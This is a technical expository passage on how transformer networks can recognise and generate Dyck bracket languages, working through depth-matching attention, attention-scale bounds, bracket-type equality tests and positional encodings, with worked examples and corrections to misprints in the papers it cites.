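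Their example is `(())(()())`. In the first round, two heads copy the symbols immediately before and after each position into the blank entries. The feed-forward network sets the active bit to 0 at an open bracket followed by a close one and at a close bracket preceded by an open one, then clears those entries for reuse. This cancels the pairs at positions 2–3, 6–7 and 8–9 and leaves `()()`. In the second round, the heads fetch the nearest symbols that are still active, and the same check cancels 1–4 and 5–10. The string belongs to the language if all active bits are now 0. To cover Dyck-(k,D), Yang and colleagues number the bracket types, so that each bracket is one of +1 to +k or −1 to −k, and repeat the second kind of round D times.

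The printed score for the second round, i/n − (a_i − 1), has a sign error. Here a_i is the active bit, so an active symbol scores i/n and a cancelled one scores i/n + 1. The book defines hard attention as picking the highest score. For the `)` at position 4, positions 1 to 3 would score 0.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the head would return the cancelled `)` at position 3. With i/n + (a_i − 1), they score 0.1, −0.8 and −0.7, and the head returns the correct partner at position 1. This corrected score matches the left head's score in the layer-per-level construction. The right head also needs its position term reversed, or it would return the farthest active symbol instead of the nearest.

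The network derives from a short program by Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. They wrote it in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. An attention step in B-RASP picks the leftmost or rightmost position that satisfies a condition, so the program finds the nearest uncancelled symbol through the rule for breaking ties and doesn't need i/n. (A later section covers what i/n assumes about positions.) The program also does the last test itself, by searching for a position that failed and outputting 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. The *Cookbook* leaves this test to an observer outside the network, or to a comparison whose weights depend on the maximum length.

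One of the program's test strings, `())((()))(`, fails for three reasons. The first round cancels the pairs at positions 1–2 and 6–7, and the second cancels 5–8, leaving four brackets. The `)` at position 3 has no partner, the `(` at position 10 never closes, and the pair 4–9 is the outermost of three nested pairs, so cancelling it would have taken a third round.

The same paper proves that strict future masks are enough for every language these networks can recognise. The right head is therefore optional, although a network without it may need more layers.

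### What the algebraic verification covers

The depth-two network has since become a test case for formal verification. Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, describe transformers in a process algebra, a notation whose equations govern how steps run in sequence or in parallel. Their basic steps are the *Cookbook*'s building blocks, such as embedding, uniform averaging and addition. They write the depth-two network as a cycle of seven stages: read a string, embed it, apply attention, apply a feed-forward network, apply both again, and output the active bits.

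Wang and colleagues verify the network with a derivation by hand. They replace every internal step with the same silent symbol, then use the axioms of the algebra to remove these symbols one by one until only the input and output steps remain. This proves that the network receives a string, emits its final active bits, and goes back to waiting for input.

This is a much weaker result than correctness. Once every internal step has become the same silent symbol, the proof no longer depends on what the steps compute, and it would go through equally well for a network that cancelled the wrong brackets. In fact, the paper repeats the *Cookbook*'s score with the wrong sign, and the theorem holds regardless. (Right after the score, the paper defines the nearest active neighbours explicitly and correctly, with 0 for a missing one, so the intended behaviour is clear.)

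Recognition depends on the claim that all active bits end at 0 exactly when the string is in Dyck-(1,2). Wang and colleagues state this without deriving it, and leave the all-zero test to the environment. They do derive the acceptance condition from the formulas for a simpler network that checks a single bracket type by counting. For the depth-two network, the argument given above for the repaired construction supplies the missing derivation, with k = 1 and D = 2.

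## Looking up the open bracket by its depth

The layer-per-level construction needs many layers because none of them computes a depth. Yao and colleagues give a two-layer construction whose first layer computes the depth of every position. In the second layer, each position attends to the latest open bracket at its own depth, which is the stack top. They prove in Theorem 4.2 that for any k and D, a two-layer soft-attention network can generate Dyck-(k,D). The network needs a future mask, the position value i/n, residual connections and layer normalisation. At each position, it stores about log k numbers of about log n bits each.

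The depth bound D appears only in the values of a few weights, so raising it adds no layers. No head attends to later positions, so a generator can keep its earlier results as the string grows, provided n is a length fixed in advance.

As before, the vector at each position holds the type code, the openness bit o_i and the position i/n. It now also has two blank entries for the depth. The running example is again `([]{()})`, with D = 3 and n = 8. The start token is at position 0 and adds nothing to the depth.

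### Why the average cannot serve as a key

The first layer does the counting with uniform attention, which averages instead of adding, so the result at position i is d_i/i.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` | `)` |
| Depth d_i | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average d_i/i | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |

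At position 6, the second layer has to find the `{` at position 4. Both positions have depth 2, but the average is 0.33 at position 6 and 0.5 at position 4. Position 3 has the same average as position 6, although its depth is 1. A head that matched positions by their averages would therefore attend to position 3 instead of position 4.

Multiplying by i would recover the depth, but a feed-forward network with ReLUs computes only piecewise linear functions, and the product of two varying numbers is not piecewise linear. Even the exact depth would not be enough, because multiplying depths gives the deepest bracket the highest score. The `(` at position 5 would score 6 and the `{` only 4.

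### Turning the depth into a direction

Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product equal to the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and less than 1 otherwise. If each depth has its own direction, the dot product therefore tests whether two depths are equal. Yao and colleagues give depth d the angle

θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)),

so that its vector is (cos θ(d), sin θ(d)). This vector points in the same direction as (D + 2 − d, d).

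| Depth (D = 3) | Direction | Unit vector | Angle | Dot product with depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.832 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | (0.970, 0.243) | 14.0° | 0.942 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (0.832, 0.555) | 33.7° | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0.555, 0.832) | 56.3° | 0.923 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | (0.243, 0.970) | 76.0° | 0.740 |

(The row for depth 4 is needed if the count includes the start token, which raises every depth by one.)

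A direction depends only on the ratio of two numbers, so the unwanted divisor i no longer matters. The network needs a second number with the same divisor, 1/i. An extra first-layer head can supply it by averaging a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. (With the start token visible, both averages have the divisor i + 1 instead of i, which leaves the ratio unchanged. In their version for unlimited depth, Yao and colleagues set this value to 1 at every position, but the average is then 1 rather than 1/i.)

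From d_i/i and 1/i, a linear map produces d_i/i and (D + 2 − d_i)/i, along with the negatives of both. At positions 4 and 6 of the example, both at depth 2, the four entries are:

- position 4: (−0.5, −0.75, 0.5, 0.75);
- position 6: (−0.33, −0.5, 0.33, 0.5).

Because the entries come in pairs of opposite sign, their mean is zero, and layer normalisation only has to divide by the standard deviation. Both vectors become (−0.78, −1.18, 0.78, 1.18). The ReLU removes the negative half, and dividing the rest by √2 leaves 0.555 and 0.832, the sine and cosine of θ(2). The two positions now have identical depth vectors. (Yao and colleagues print a factor of ½ where the calculation gives √2. The factor depends on the width of the vector but not on the position, so the next linear map can remove it.)

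The type code, openness bit and position would change the standard deviation, so the linear map sets them to zero before the normalisation, and the residual connection restores them afterwards. A standard transformer has no such map and normalises the whole vector, so in the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues modify the architecture by adding a matrix before the normalisation.

Practical versions of the normalisation add a small constant to the variance. Because the four entries shrink as i grows, this constant makes later keys slightly shorter than earlier ones, which works against the preference for the latest bracket. With a common setting of 0.00001, D = 3 and a depth of 2, the difference this makes between two candidates near the end of the string outweighs the tie-break term once the string is longer than about 60 symbols. Multiplying the four entries by 1,000 before normalising raises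 this limit to about 60,000 symbols.

### Other ways to compare depths

Pairing d with D + 2 − d keeps the directions well apart. The points (D + 2 − d, d) are evenly spaced along a sloping line, and normalising projects them onto the unit circle. Neighbouring points are closest in angle where the line is farthest from the origin, at depths 0 and 1. Their dot product is (D + 1)/√((D + 1)² + 1), or about 1 − 1/(2(D + 1)²). Yao and colleagues use a looser bound, that the dot product of vectors for different depths is below 1 − 1/(10D²).

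A better-known relative of this vector has a constant 1 as its second coordinate. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) normalises (x, 1, −x, −1), calls the result a layer-norm hash, and proves that two hashes have a dot product of 1 only if the numbers are equal. The hash needs no upper limit on x, but the vectors for large numbers crowd together near 90°. With D = 10, the dot product for depths 9 and 10 is only 0.00006 below 1, whereas the smallest gap in Yao and colleagues' version is 0.004. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses the hash to attend to the rightmost match and to check equality, with a guaranteed gap of at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²) between unequal whole numbers up to T.

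Other methods separate the depths more widely but need more space or more information. One gives each depth its own vector entry, which is 1 for that depth and 0 for all others. The vectors for different depths then have a dot product of 0, but each vector needs D + 1 entries. The two-layer construction uses vectors with two entries, and at D = 3 those for neighbouring depths are only 14 to 23 degrees apart. Friedman and colleagues nevertheless summarise it as using orthogonal depth vectors.

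Another method uses the score 2d_i·d_j − d_j², which equals d_i² − (d_i − d_j)². The score is highest where the depths are equal and at least 1 lower at any other depth. The key has to contain d_j and d_j², neither divided by j. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove such a divisor without layer normalisation. Its attention head uses a score of the same form to attend to the position whose number equals the count, and retrieves the count from that position. This takes an additional attention layer and requires j and j² as inputs.

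### The score and its margins

The depth-matching head in the second layer combines the three conditions of the matching rule in one score. The query at position i consists of 20D² times the depth vector, followed by 1 and 2. The key at position j consists of the depth vector, j/n and the openness bit. Writing v_i for the depth vector at position i, the score is

20D² (v_i · v_j) + j/n + 2o_j.

The first term raises the score for positions at the right depth, the last raises it for open brackets, and j/n breaks ties. The latest open bracket at the right depth is at position j* and scores 20D² + 2 + j*/n. Every other visible position falls into one of three groups.

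| Competing position j | Its score | Shortfall against j* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong depth | below 20D² + j/n | more than 1 |
| Right depth, close bracket | 20D² + j/n | at least 1 |
| Right depth, earlier open bracket | 20D² + 2 + j/n | at least 2/n |

At a wrong depth, the dot product is below 1 − 1/(10D²), so the first term loses more than 20D²/(10D²) = 2. This cancels the bonus of 2 for an open bracket, which explains the factor of 20. The actual loss is at least 2.1 for D = 1 and 5.4 for D = 3, and the minimum approaches 10 as D grows. A competitor at a wrong depth can gain at most 1 by coming later. A close bracket at the right depth doesn't get the bonus of 2, and it too can gain at most 1 by coming later.

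An earlier open bracket at the right depth has the same score as the highest-scoring one except for the tie-break term. Two positions with the same depth are always an even number of steps apart, so their scores differ by at least 2/n.

In the example, 20D² is 180. At position 6, where the depth is 2, the scores are as follows.

| Position j | Symbol | Depth | 180 (v_6 · v_j) | j/8 | 2o_j | Score | Softmax weight |
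|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 149.77 | 0 | 2 | 151.77 | 0% |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.51 | 0.125 | 2 | 171.64 | 0% |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 0.25 | 2 | 182.25 | 40% |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 169.51 | 0.375 | 0 | 169.89 | 0% |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 180 | 0.5 | 2 | 182.5 | 51% |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 166.15 | 0.625 | 2 | 168.78 | 0% |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 180 | 0.75 | 0 | 180.75 | 9% |

Hard attention picks the `{` at position 4, the correct stack top, and copies its vector to position 6. The feed-forward network can then use that vector to determine which close bracket may come next.

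The same scores find the partner of the `}` at position 7 in the recognition version, which uses the depth before the close bracket for the query. That depth is also 2, and a strict future mask leaves the same positions visible. (The printed query for this version ends in 1, but the score next to it contains 2o_j, so the 1 should be a 2.)

When the depth is 0, the start token must have the highest score. At position 8 it scores 180 + 0 + 2 = 182, and the `)` at position 8 scores 180 + 1 + 0 = 181. This margin of 1 is the smallest possible over a close bracket, according to the table of margins.

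### Ordinary softmax blends the candidates

The last column of the example shows the weights from an ordinary softmax. The four positions at other depths get almost no weight, because the factor of 180 has magnified their shortfall to more than 10. The three positions at depth 2 share the attention, so the head returns a mixture of 51% `{`, 40% `[` and 9% `)`.

The mixture gets worse in longer strings. For example, a 700-symbol string can consist of a `(`, 348 copies of `[]`, and then `{})`. At the `{`, that bracket is the stack top, but 348 earlier open brackets have the same depth. Neighbouring candidates differ in score by 2/700, or about 0.003, and the `{` gets less than 0.5% of the weight.

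Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but they describe the depth-matching head in its second layer as a hard-attention head. The first layer uses uniform soft attention, so Yang and colleagues, in their paper on simulating hard attention, describe the network as a mixture of soft and average-hard attention (which splits the weight equally between tied positions). The second layer needs an attention scale for the network to use softmax throughout.

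### How large the attention scale has to be

Let s be the attention scale. The nearest earlier open bracket at the right depth is at least two positions back, so it gets at most r = e^(−2s/n) times the weight of the right bracket. The next one is at least four positions back and gets at most r² times that weight, the one after it r³, and so on. Relative to the right bracket, all of these weights together add up to at most

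1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r),

and the right bracket's share is at least 1 − r. All other positions score at least 1 lower, so at the scales that follow their contribution is negligible.

For a share of 99%, r has to be 0.01, which gives

s = (n/2) ln 100 ≈ 2.3n.

That is about 18 for n = 8 and about 1,600 for n = 700, the length of the longest strings on which Yao and colleagues trained networks for D = 10. In the example, a scale of 18.4 raises the difference between `{` and `[` from 0.25 to 4.6, which makes the weights 99% and 1%.

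A lower scale is enough if a feed-forward network rounds the result. Yang and colleagues use one that turns values of ¼ or less into 0 and values of ¾ or more into 1. Each bit of the type code then only needs to be within ¼ of its true value, so the correct bracket needs only 75% of the attention. This lowers the required scale to about 0.7n, or 5.5 for n = 8 and 485 for n = 700.

Yao and colleagues give a larger figure, n log(nD), for the layer-per-level construction, but they don't derive it. A logarithm can come from rounding the attention weights. If the weights are rounded to multiples of 1/(Cn), for some large constant C, a competing position's weight rounds to zero only when it is below 1/(2Cn). In the depth-matching head, this requires a scale of about (n/2) ln(2Cn), or 3,300 for n = 700 and C = 10. Rounding then produces exact hard attention, whereas the smaller scale leaves an error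 of up to 1%.

A logarithm also appears if the proof treats all competitors as equally close, as a general lemma in the *Cookbook* of Yang and colleagues does. The lemma bounds the misplaced weight by n times e^(−g), where g is the smallest difference in the scaled scores. Using this bound to guarantee 99% of the weight on the correct bracket at n = 700 would require a scale of about 3,900. The sum above avoids the logarithm because more distant brackets also have lower scores. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for tie-break terms proportional to j/n, showing that a scale proportional to n keeps the error below a fixed level at every length.

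They also argue that the factor of n is the best possible for their networks, which omit layer normalisation. Hahn's result implies that changing one input symbol changes the output of such a network by only about 1/n, unless some quantity inside it grows with n.

### A fixed divisor in place of n

The scale depends on n because the tie-break term does. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues instead encode position i as i/6000, regardless of the string's length. Hard attention still gives the same result for strings of up to 6,000 symbols, because the order of the scores is the same. With softmax, the closest candidates always differ by at least 2/6000, so a single scale of about 13,800 gives 99% at every length. This is far more than the 18 that a string of 8 symbols needs with i/n, but the larger scale does no harm.

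With i/n and a constant scale, accuracy declines as strings get longer. A scale of 1,600 guarantees 99% at n = 700 but only about 90% at n = 1,400, because the scores of neighbouring candidates are half as far apart, and 37% at n = 7,000. To prevent this, the scale has to change with the length of each string, for example through an input that contains n.

A fixed divisor can fail on long inputs. The term i/6000 exceeds 1 after position 6,000, so later positions can gain more than the margins allow for. If the stack top is 12,000 positions back, a close bracket of the same depth at the current position gains 2 more from its position than the stack top does, which equals the stack top's bonus for being open. The two brackets then tie, and at any greater distance the close bracket scores higher.

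### Without a bound on depth

Yao and colleagues extend the construction to Dyck-k, which has no depth limit, by replacing D with n in the angle. The directions for different depths then differ by as little as 1/(10n²) in their dot product. They keep the coefficient of the depth term at 20 and shrink the tie-break term to j/n³, so that a later position can't make up for a wrong depth.

By the same calculation, the scale for 99% becomes about 2.3n³, or 790 million for n = 700. Yang and colleagues get a similar order, n³ log n, from a general argument that covers this algorithm. Using 20n² as the coefficient and keeping j/n would bring the scale back to 2.3n, but the scaled scores would be just as large because the factor of n² would be in the query instead.

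## Comparing types and deciding on the whole string

After the depth-matching head runs, each position holds its own vector, which includes its depth, and a copy of the stack top's vector, which includes a type code. In generation, the feed-forward network uses both vectors to determine which symbols may come next. Recognition takes more work because the network must check that every close bracket matches its partner's type and combine the results from all positions into one answer.

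### From the stack top to the next symbol

The running example `([]{()})` has three types of bracket, so a two-bit code is enough: 01 for round, 10 for square, 11 for curly, and 00 for the start token. Open and close brackets of the same type share a code.

In the construction of Yao and colleagues, the feed-forward network outputs the fetched code, the same code with every bit flipped, and one extra bit that is 1 when another open bracket is allowed. The extra bit depends on whether the depth is below D. With D = 3, the second entry s of the depth vector is 0.555 at depth 2 and 0.832 at depth 3, so the expression

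1 − (ReLU(s − 0.555) − ReLU(s − 0.832)) / 0.277

equals 1 up to depth 2 and 0 from depth 3 onwards.

A final linear map scores every possible next symbol. With L-bit codes, an open bracket scores L if the extra bit is 1 and scores 0 otherwise. A close bracket scores one point for each bit of its own code that matches the fetched code. Multiplying the two codes counts the 1s they share, and multiplying the two flipped codes counts the 0s. Legal symbols therefore score L, and all others score at most L − 1.

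| After position | Depth | Fetched code | `(`, `[` and `{` | `)` | `]` | `}` | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 01, from `(` | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 11, from `{` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 00, from the start token | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In each row, the symbols that score 2 are the legal ones.

The table corrects two problems in the printed map. The map has no row for the end token, and at depth 0 it replaces the fetched code with zeros, so a close bracket whose own code is all zeros would get the full score with nothing to close. The table reserves the all-zero code for the start token and gives the end token a row with that code.

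A gap of one point is not always enough to meet the definition of generation, which requires a single probability threshold for all prefixes. With 100 bracket types and seven-bit codes, a legal symbol below the maximum depth has a probability of at most 1%, because it shares the top score with at least 100 others. At the maximum depth, an illegal close bracket whose code differs from the right one in a single bit gets about 4%, so no single threshold separates the two. Multiplying all the scores by a factor larger than ln(2k + 1) fixes this, because each of the 2k + 1 symbols then has a probability of at least 1/(2k + 1) if it is legal and less than that if it is not. For 100 types, the factor must be larger than about 5.3.

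Yao and colleagues also stop the generator from opening brackets it has no room to close. If the length limit is n and the depth after position i equals n − i, every remaining place must hold a close bracket. With a limit of eight brackets, this applies after position 6 of the example, where two brackets are open and two places remain. Only `}` is then legal, even though the depth is below 3.

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) sets a stricter standard for generation, requiring the network to reproduce a given probability distribution over opening a bracket, closing one or ending the string, and over bracket types. The network also compares the fetched code with every close bracket's code by a dot product, but it adds the logarithms of the desired probabilities to the scores and lowers the scores of illegal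 symbols by at least a constant C. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is at most 2(k + 1)e^(−C). For three types (k = 3), a C of about 6.7 keeps the distance within 0.01.

### Why recognition takes a third layer

A generator can be used as a recogniser by checking each symbol, including the end token, against its predictions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* gives this as a reason to train on prediction, which needs only valid strings. A classifier would also need invalid strings, and it is hard to choose ones that a model can't reject by a shortcut. For example, replacing one bracket in a valid string always leaves some type with unequal numbers of open and close brackets, so a model could reject the string by counting.

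The generator's output at the last position is not enough to determine whether the whole string is valid. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) notes that when a model is trained to generate valid strings, its score for the end token indicates whether a string is complete. That score distinguishes `(())` from the unfinished `((`, but it can be high despite an earlier mistake. After `([)]` the depth is 0, so the two-layer generator fetches the start token and allows the string to end.

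A recogniser has to check every position and bring the results together itself, and only attention moves information between positions. In the two-layer construction, the comparison of types takes place in the second feed-forward network, after the last attention step. Collecting the results therefore needs another layer. This is why Yao and colleagues need two layers for generation in Theorem 4.2 but three for recognition in Corollary B.2. (The corollary says "generate", in both the preprint and the conference version, but it comes under a heading about recognition. Only the preprint includes the proof.)

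### The three-layer recogniser

The first layer counts depth as before, but an arbitrary string can have a depth below 0 or above D. The feed-forward network therefore clips the depth before turning it into a direction. It receives d_i/i and 1/i and computes, in order,

- a = ReLU(d_i/i + 1/i);
- b = ReLU((D + 2)/i − a);
- c = ReLU((D + 2)/i − b).

Every term has the same divisor i, so the network can clip the depth without first recovering it. Multiplying c by i gives the clipped depth, which is one higher than the real depth when the real depth is within the allowed range.

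| Depth, with D = 3 | −1 or less | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Direction | (5, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) |

The first and last columns show the error cases. Yao and colleagues set the error bit when the sine of the angle is 0 or 1. The sine is already 0.970 at depth 3, which is close to the upper error value of 1. The cosine separates these two cases better because it falls from 0.243 at depth 3 to 0 above that depth.

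The second layer finds the partner of each close bracket, using d_(i-1) in the query. The network prepares the depth vectors for both d_i − 1 and d_i + 1 and uses the openness bit o_i to choose between them. For each pair of entries, u from the first vector and v from the second, it computes ReLU(u − (1 − o_i)) + ReLU(v − o_i). The entries lie between 0 and 1 for every lookup that matters, so subtracting 1 from the unwanted entry makes its ReLU 0. The feed-forward network then compares the two brackets' type codes and sets the close bracket's error bit if they differ.

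(Two more misprints affect this step. The formula for the cosine repeats the sine of d_i + 1 in its second term. The final description of the partner also asks for the right depth *or* an open bracket, where it needs *and*. With "or", the answer would always be position i − 1.)

According to the proof, the last layer is identical to the one in the layer-per-level construction, which rejects a string if any match bit is 0. But that construction also has heads that attend to later positions. Here every head has a future mask, so an open bracket can't attend to the bracket that closes it, and its match bit can't show whether it has a partner. The proof does not explain how the network detects the unclosed brackets in `((`. Match bits are unnecessary if the end token tests for unclosed brackets instead. If neither special token changes the depth, the depth at the end token is the final depth,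 and the end token can set its own error bit unless that depth is 0.

### Testing whether two codes are equal

For two bits x and y, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. Adding this up over all bits gives h, the number of bits in which the two codes differ. Then ReLU(1 − h) is 1 for equal codes and 0 for different ones. For codes of L bits, the test takes 2L + 1 ReLUs.

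In the running example, the partner of the `}` at position 7 is the `{` at position 4. If that `{` were a `[`, the test would have to fail.

| | `{` with `}` | `[` with `}` |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 11 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Difference in the first bit | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in the second bit | 0 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(1 − h) | 1 | 0 |
| Gate as printed | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the result of the gate in Lemma A.1 of Yao and colleagues, which both of their recognisers use. The gate uses AND, OR and NOT to test whether each pair of bits is equal, then joins the tests with OR. It therefore returns 1 if the codes agree in any bit, and it accepts `[}` because both codes begin with 1. Joining the tests with AND corrects the mistake. The conference version has the same OR. The mistake is easy to overlook with two bracket types and a one-bit code, because there is only one test and so nothing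 to join.

The test above applies ReLU twice in a row. A standard feed-forward network applies it only once, though Yao and colleagues allow several stages. A single stage is enough if the network treats each code as a binary number and takes the difference u of the two numbers. The expression ReLU(u + 1) − 2ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − 1) is 1 when u is 0 and 0 when u is any other whole number. This needs only three ReLUs, but it is more sensitive to softmax errors. In a seven-bit code the first bit counts for 64, so an error of 0.01 in that bit shifts u by 0.64 but shifts h, the number of differing bits, by only 0.01.

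Hayakawa and Sato also use a single stage, but their test returns a signed number instead of a bit, and the next layer needs only the sign. Their codes consist of +1s and −1s, except for the start token's code, which is all zeros. For a close bracket, the network computes 2 minus twice the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. This gives 2 when the codes are equal and −2 when they differ in one place. The network then multiplies the result by a positive factor. Open brackets get a large bonus that always keeps their result positive.

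For a close bracket without a partner, the head retrieves the start token, and each place of the bracket's code then differs from zero by 1. The value is 2 − 2L, where L is the number of places in the code, so it is −2 or less when the code has at least two places. With two bracket types, the code has only one place and the value is 0, but the proof requires a negative number. Adding a second place to the code lowers the value to −2.

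### Collecting the errors

Without match bits, the score in the last layer is the error bit, so the end token receives a 1 if there is an error anywhere and a 0 otherwise.

Softmax can pick out an error with a much smaller attention scale than the depth-matching head needs. A position with an error always scores 1 more than a position without one, regardless of the string's length, and the score needs no tie-break term because the head can attend to any error. To give a single error 99% of the attention among 700 positions, the scale has to be ln(99 × 699), or about 11. The depth-matching head needs a scale of about 1,600 at that length.

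Hayakawa and Sato use the start token as a default. The start token scores 0, and every other position scores below −C if it passes the test and above C if it fails. The value is 0 at the start token and 1 everywhere else, so the head returns approximately 0 when every position passes and approximately 1 when at least one fails.

They describe C as a sufficiently large constant, but with softmax it has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Each position that passes still gets up to e^(−C) times the start token's weight, so if C were fixed, these weights would add up to more than the start token's in a long enough valid string. At C = 10 and 700 positions, they add up to at most about 0.03 times the start token's weight.

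The last feed-forward network in their construction adds the result to a number that is positive if the final depth is above 0 and zero otherwise. The sum is close to 0 only if no position fails and no bracket remains open, and a threshold turns it into the final answer.

### Why the earliest error is enough

The matching rule holds only for valid prefixes. After the first error in a string, the head may therefore fetch a bracket unrelated to the stack top, and the test at that position may give the wrong result. Hayakawa and Sato show that this does not affect the decision on the whole string.

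A string belongs to Dyck-k if it is a valid prefix and its final depth is 0, and their argument treats these two conditions separately. The test at position i is supposed to determine whether the string up to i is a valid prefix, but it is guaranteed to be right only if the string up to i − 1 is also a valid prefix.

If the whole string is a valid prefix, every shorter prefix is valid too, so the guarantee applies at every position and no test reports an error. If the string is not a valid prefix, let i be the first position where it stops being one. The prefix before i is valid, so the guarantee applies at i and the test there correctly reports an error. Later tests may miss errors or report false ones, but the string is already invalid, and one report is enough to reject it.

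Three invalid strings show the different ways this can happen.

| String | Depths | Test at each bracket | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([)]` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | pass, pass, error, error | 0 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | pass, pass, error, pass | 0 |
| `((` | 1, 2 | pass, pass | 2 |

In `([)]`, the `)` at position 3 attends to the open bracket of depth 2, which is the `[` at position 2. Their codes, 10 and 01, differ, so the test reports an error. The `]` at position 4 attends to the `(` at position 1, which gives a second error, but the first is enough to reject the string.

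At position 3 of `())(`, the attention head searches for an open bracket of depth 0 and finds only the start token, whose code matches no bracket, so the test reports an error. The recogniser with clipping also reports an error here because the depth is −1. The `(` at position 4 brings the depth back to 0 and passes its test, although `())(` is not a valid prefix. This `(` has the same depth as the start token and comes later, so if another `)` followed, the search would return this `(` instead. Hayakawa and Sato's test would then find equal codes and report no error at the new `)`. The error at position 3 still causes a rejection.

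The string `((` contains no error of this kind, because it is a valid prefix that `))` would complete. Its final depth of 2 is the only reason to reject it, so the recogniser needs the separate test at the end.

The same argument covers the depth bound in Yao and colleagues' recogniser, with "valid prefix" now meaning a prefix of some string in Dyck-(k,D). Clipping gives all depths above D the same direction, so the head can fetch the wrong open bracket at those depths. With D = 1, for example, the `[` and `{` in `([{}])` have depths 2 and 3 but the same clipped depth. The `]` at position 5 therefore fetches the later `{` instead of its partner `[`, and the network reports a false type mismatch. The rejection is still correct, because the `[` at position 2 has already exceeded the bound and set its error bit.

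## What each construction assumes about positions

Networks that check brackets use position for three purposes:

- to pick the latest of several candidates. At position 6 of `([]{()})`, the open brackets at positions 2 and 4 both have the right depth, and only their order shows which is the stack top;
- to turn averages into counts. Uniform attention gives d_i/i, and a network needs a second number with the same divisor to get from there to the depth;
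- to tell left from right, because the partner of a close bracket always comes before it.

All the constructions use masks to set direction. Without a mask, the left head in the second layer of the layer-per-level construction would match the `}` at position 7 with the `)` at position 8 instead of the `{` at position 4, because both are still unmatched and the `)` has a score of 0.8, twice that of the `{`. Counting also depends on the mask, since without it every position would compute the same average over the whole string.

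| Construction | Source of the tie-break | Source of the counts | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-per-level | i/n | no counting | future and past |
| Two-layer, depth up to D | i/n | 1/i, from the start token | future |
| Two-layer, any depth | i/n³ | 1/i and n/i | future |
| No positional encoding | an angle, from the start token | the start token | future |
| Hard attention with a tie rule | the rule | no counting | future, or both |

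### One number per position

Vaswani and colleagues add the position vector to the symbol's vector, so the two share the same entries. Yao and colleagues put the position, i/n, in its own entry, so each head can use it or ignore it. The depth-matching head gives it a weight of 1, and the counting head gives it a weight of 0.

Dividing the position i by n keeps the tie-break term within the margins of the depth-matching score. Without the division, the `{` at position 4 in the running example would score 180 + 4 + 2 = 186 and the `)` at position 6 would score 180 + 6 = 186, so the two would tie.

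The drawback is that n has to be known in advance. This is easy for a recogniser, which receives a complete string. The length of a generator's string isn't known until generation ends, so the designer has to set a maximum beforehand and use that as n.

The value i/n does not help with counting, because 1/i is not a piecewise linear function of i/n, so a feed-forward network with ReLUs can't compute it exactly. Yao and colleagues allow 1/i to come from either an extra head or an extra positional encoding. With the extra head, the two-layer construction gets position from two sources, using i/n to break ties and the start token to count.

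### Three values for unlimited depth

The version of the two-layer construction for Dyck-k, Theorem B.3 of Yao and colleagues, needs three positional values: n, i/n and i/n³.

The value n takes the place of D in the angle arctan(d/(n + 2 − d)). D was a constant in the weights, whereas n varies with the input, so the network has to receive it as an input. A first-layer head turns it into n/i, which has the same divisor as d_i/i. (As printed, the head averages the value n over all positions, which gives n again. It gives n/i if the encoding holds n at the start token and 0 everywhere else.)

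The generator uses i/n to enforce the length limit, which stops it from opening brackets once the depth equals n − i. It represents both the depth and n − i as directions so that it can compare them. Yao and colleagues normalise the pair i/n and 1 − i/n, which gives the direction (i, n − i), but a depth of n − i has the direction (i + 2, n − i). At position 6 with n = 8, the depth and n − i are both 2, yet their angles are 14.0° and 18.4°, so the network would not detect that they are equal. Normalising 1 + 2/i and n/i − 1 instead gives 14.0° for both, and the first layer already supplies 1/i and n/i.

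The value i/n³ breaks ties. It has to be this small because the directions for different depths are very close together. Even with the depth term's coefficient of 20, a wrong depth is only guaranteed to lower the score by 2/n². A tie-break term of j/n can add almost 1 to a later position's score, and j/n² can add up to 1/n. Both are more than 2/n² in any string of useful length. The term j/n³ can add at most 1/n², so the penalty for a wrong depth is always larger than the gain from a later position.

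The running example shows the difference if the maximum length is 100. At position 6, the correct match is the unmatched `{` at position 4. The closest alternative is the `(` at position 5, which has depth 3 and is already closed.

| Tie-break term | Score of `{` at 4 | Score of `(` at 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| j/n | 22.040000 | 22.048940 | wrong |
| j/n² | 22.000400 | 21.999440 | right |
| j/n³ | 22.000004 | 21.998945 | right |

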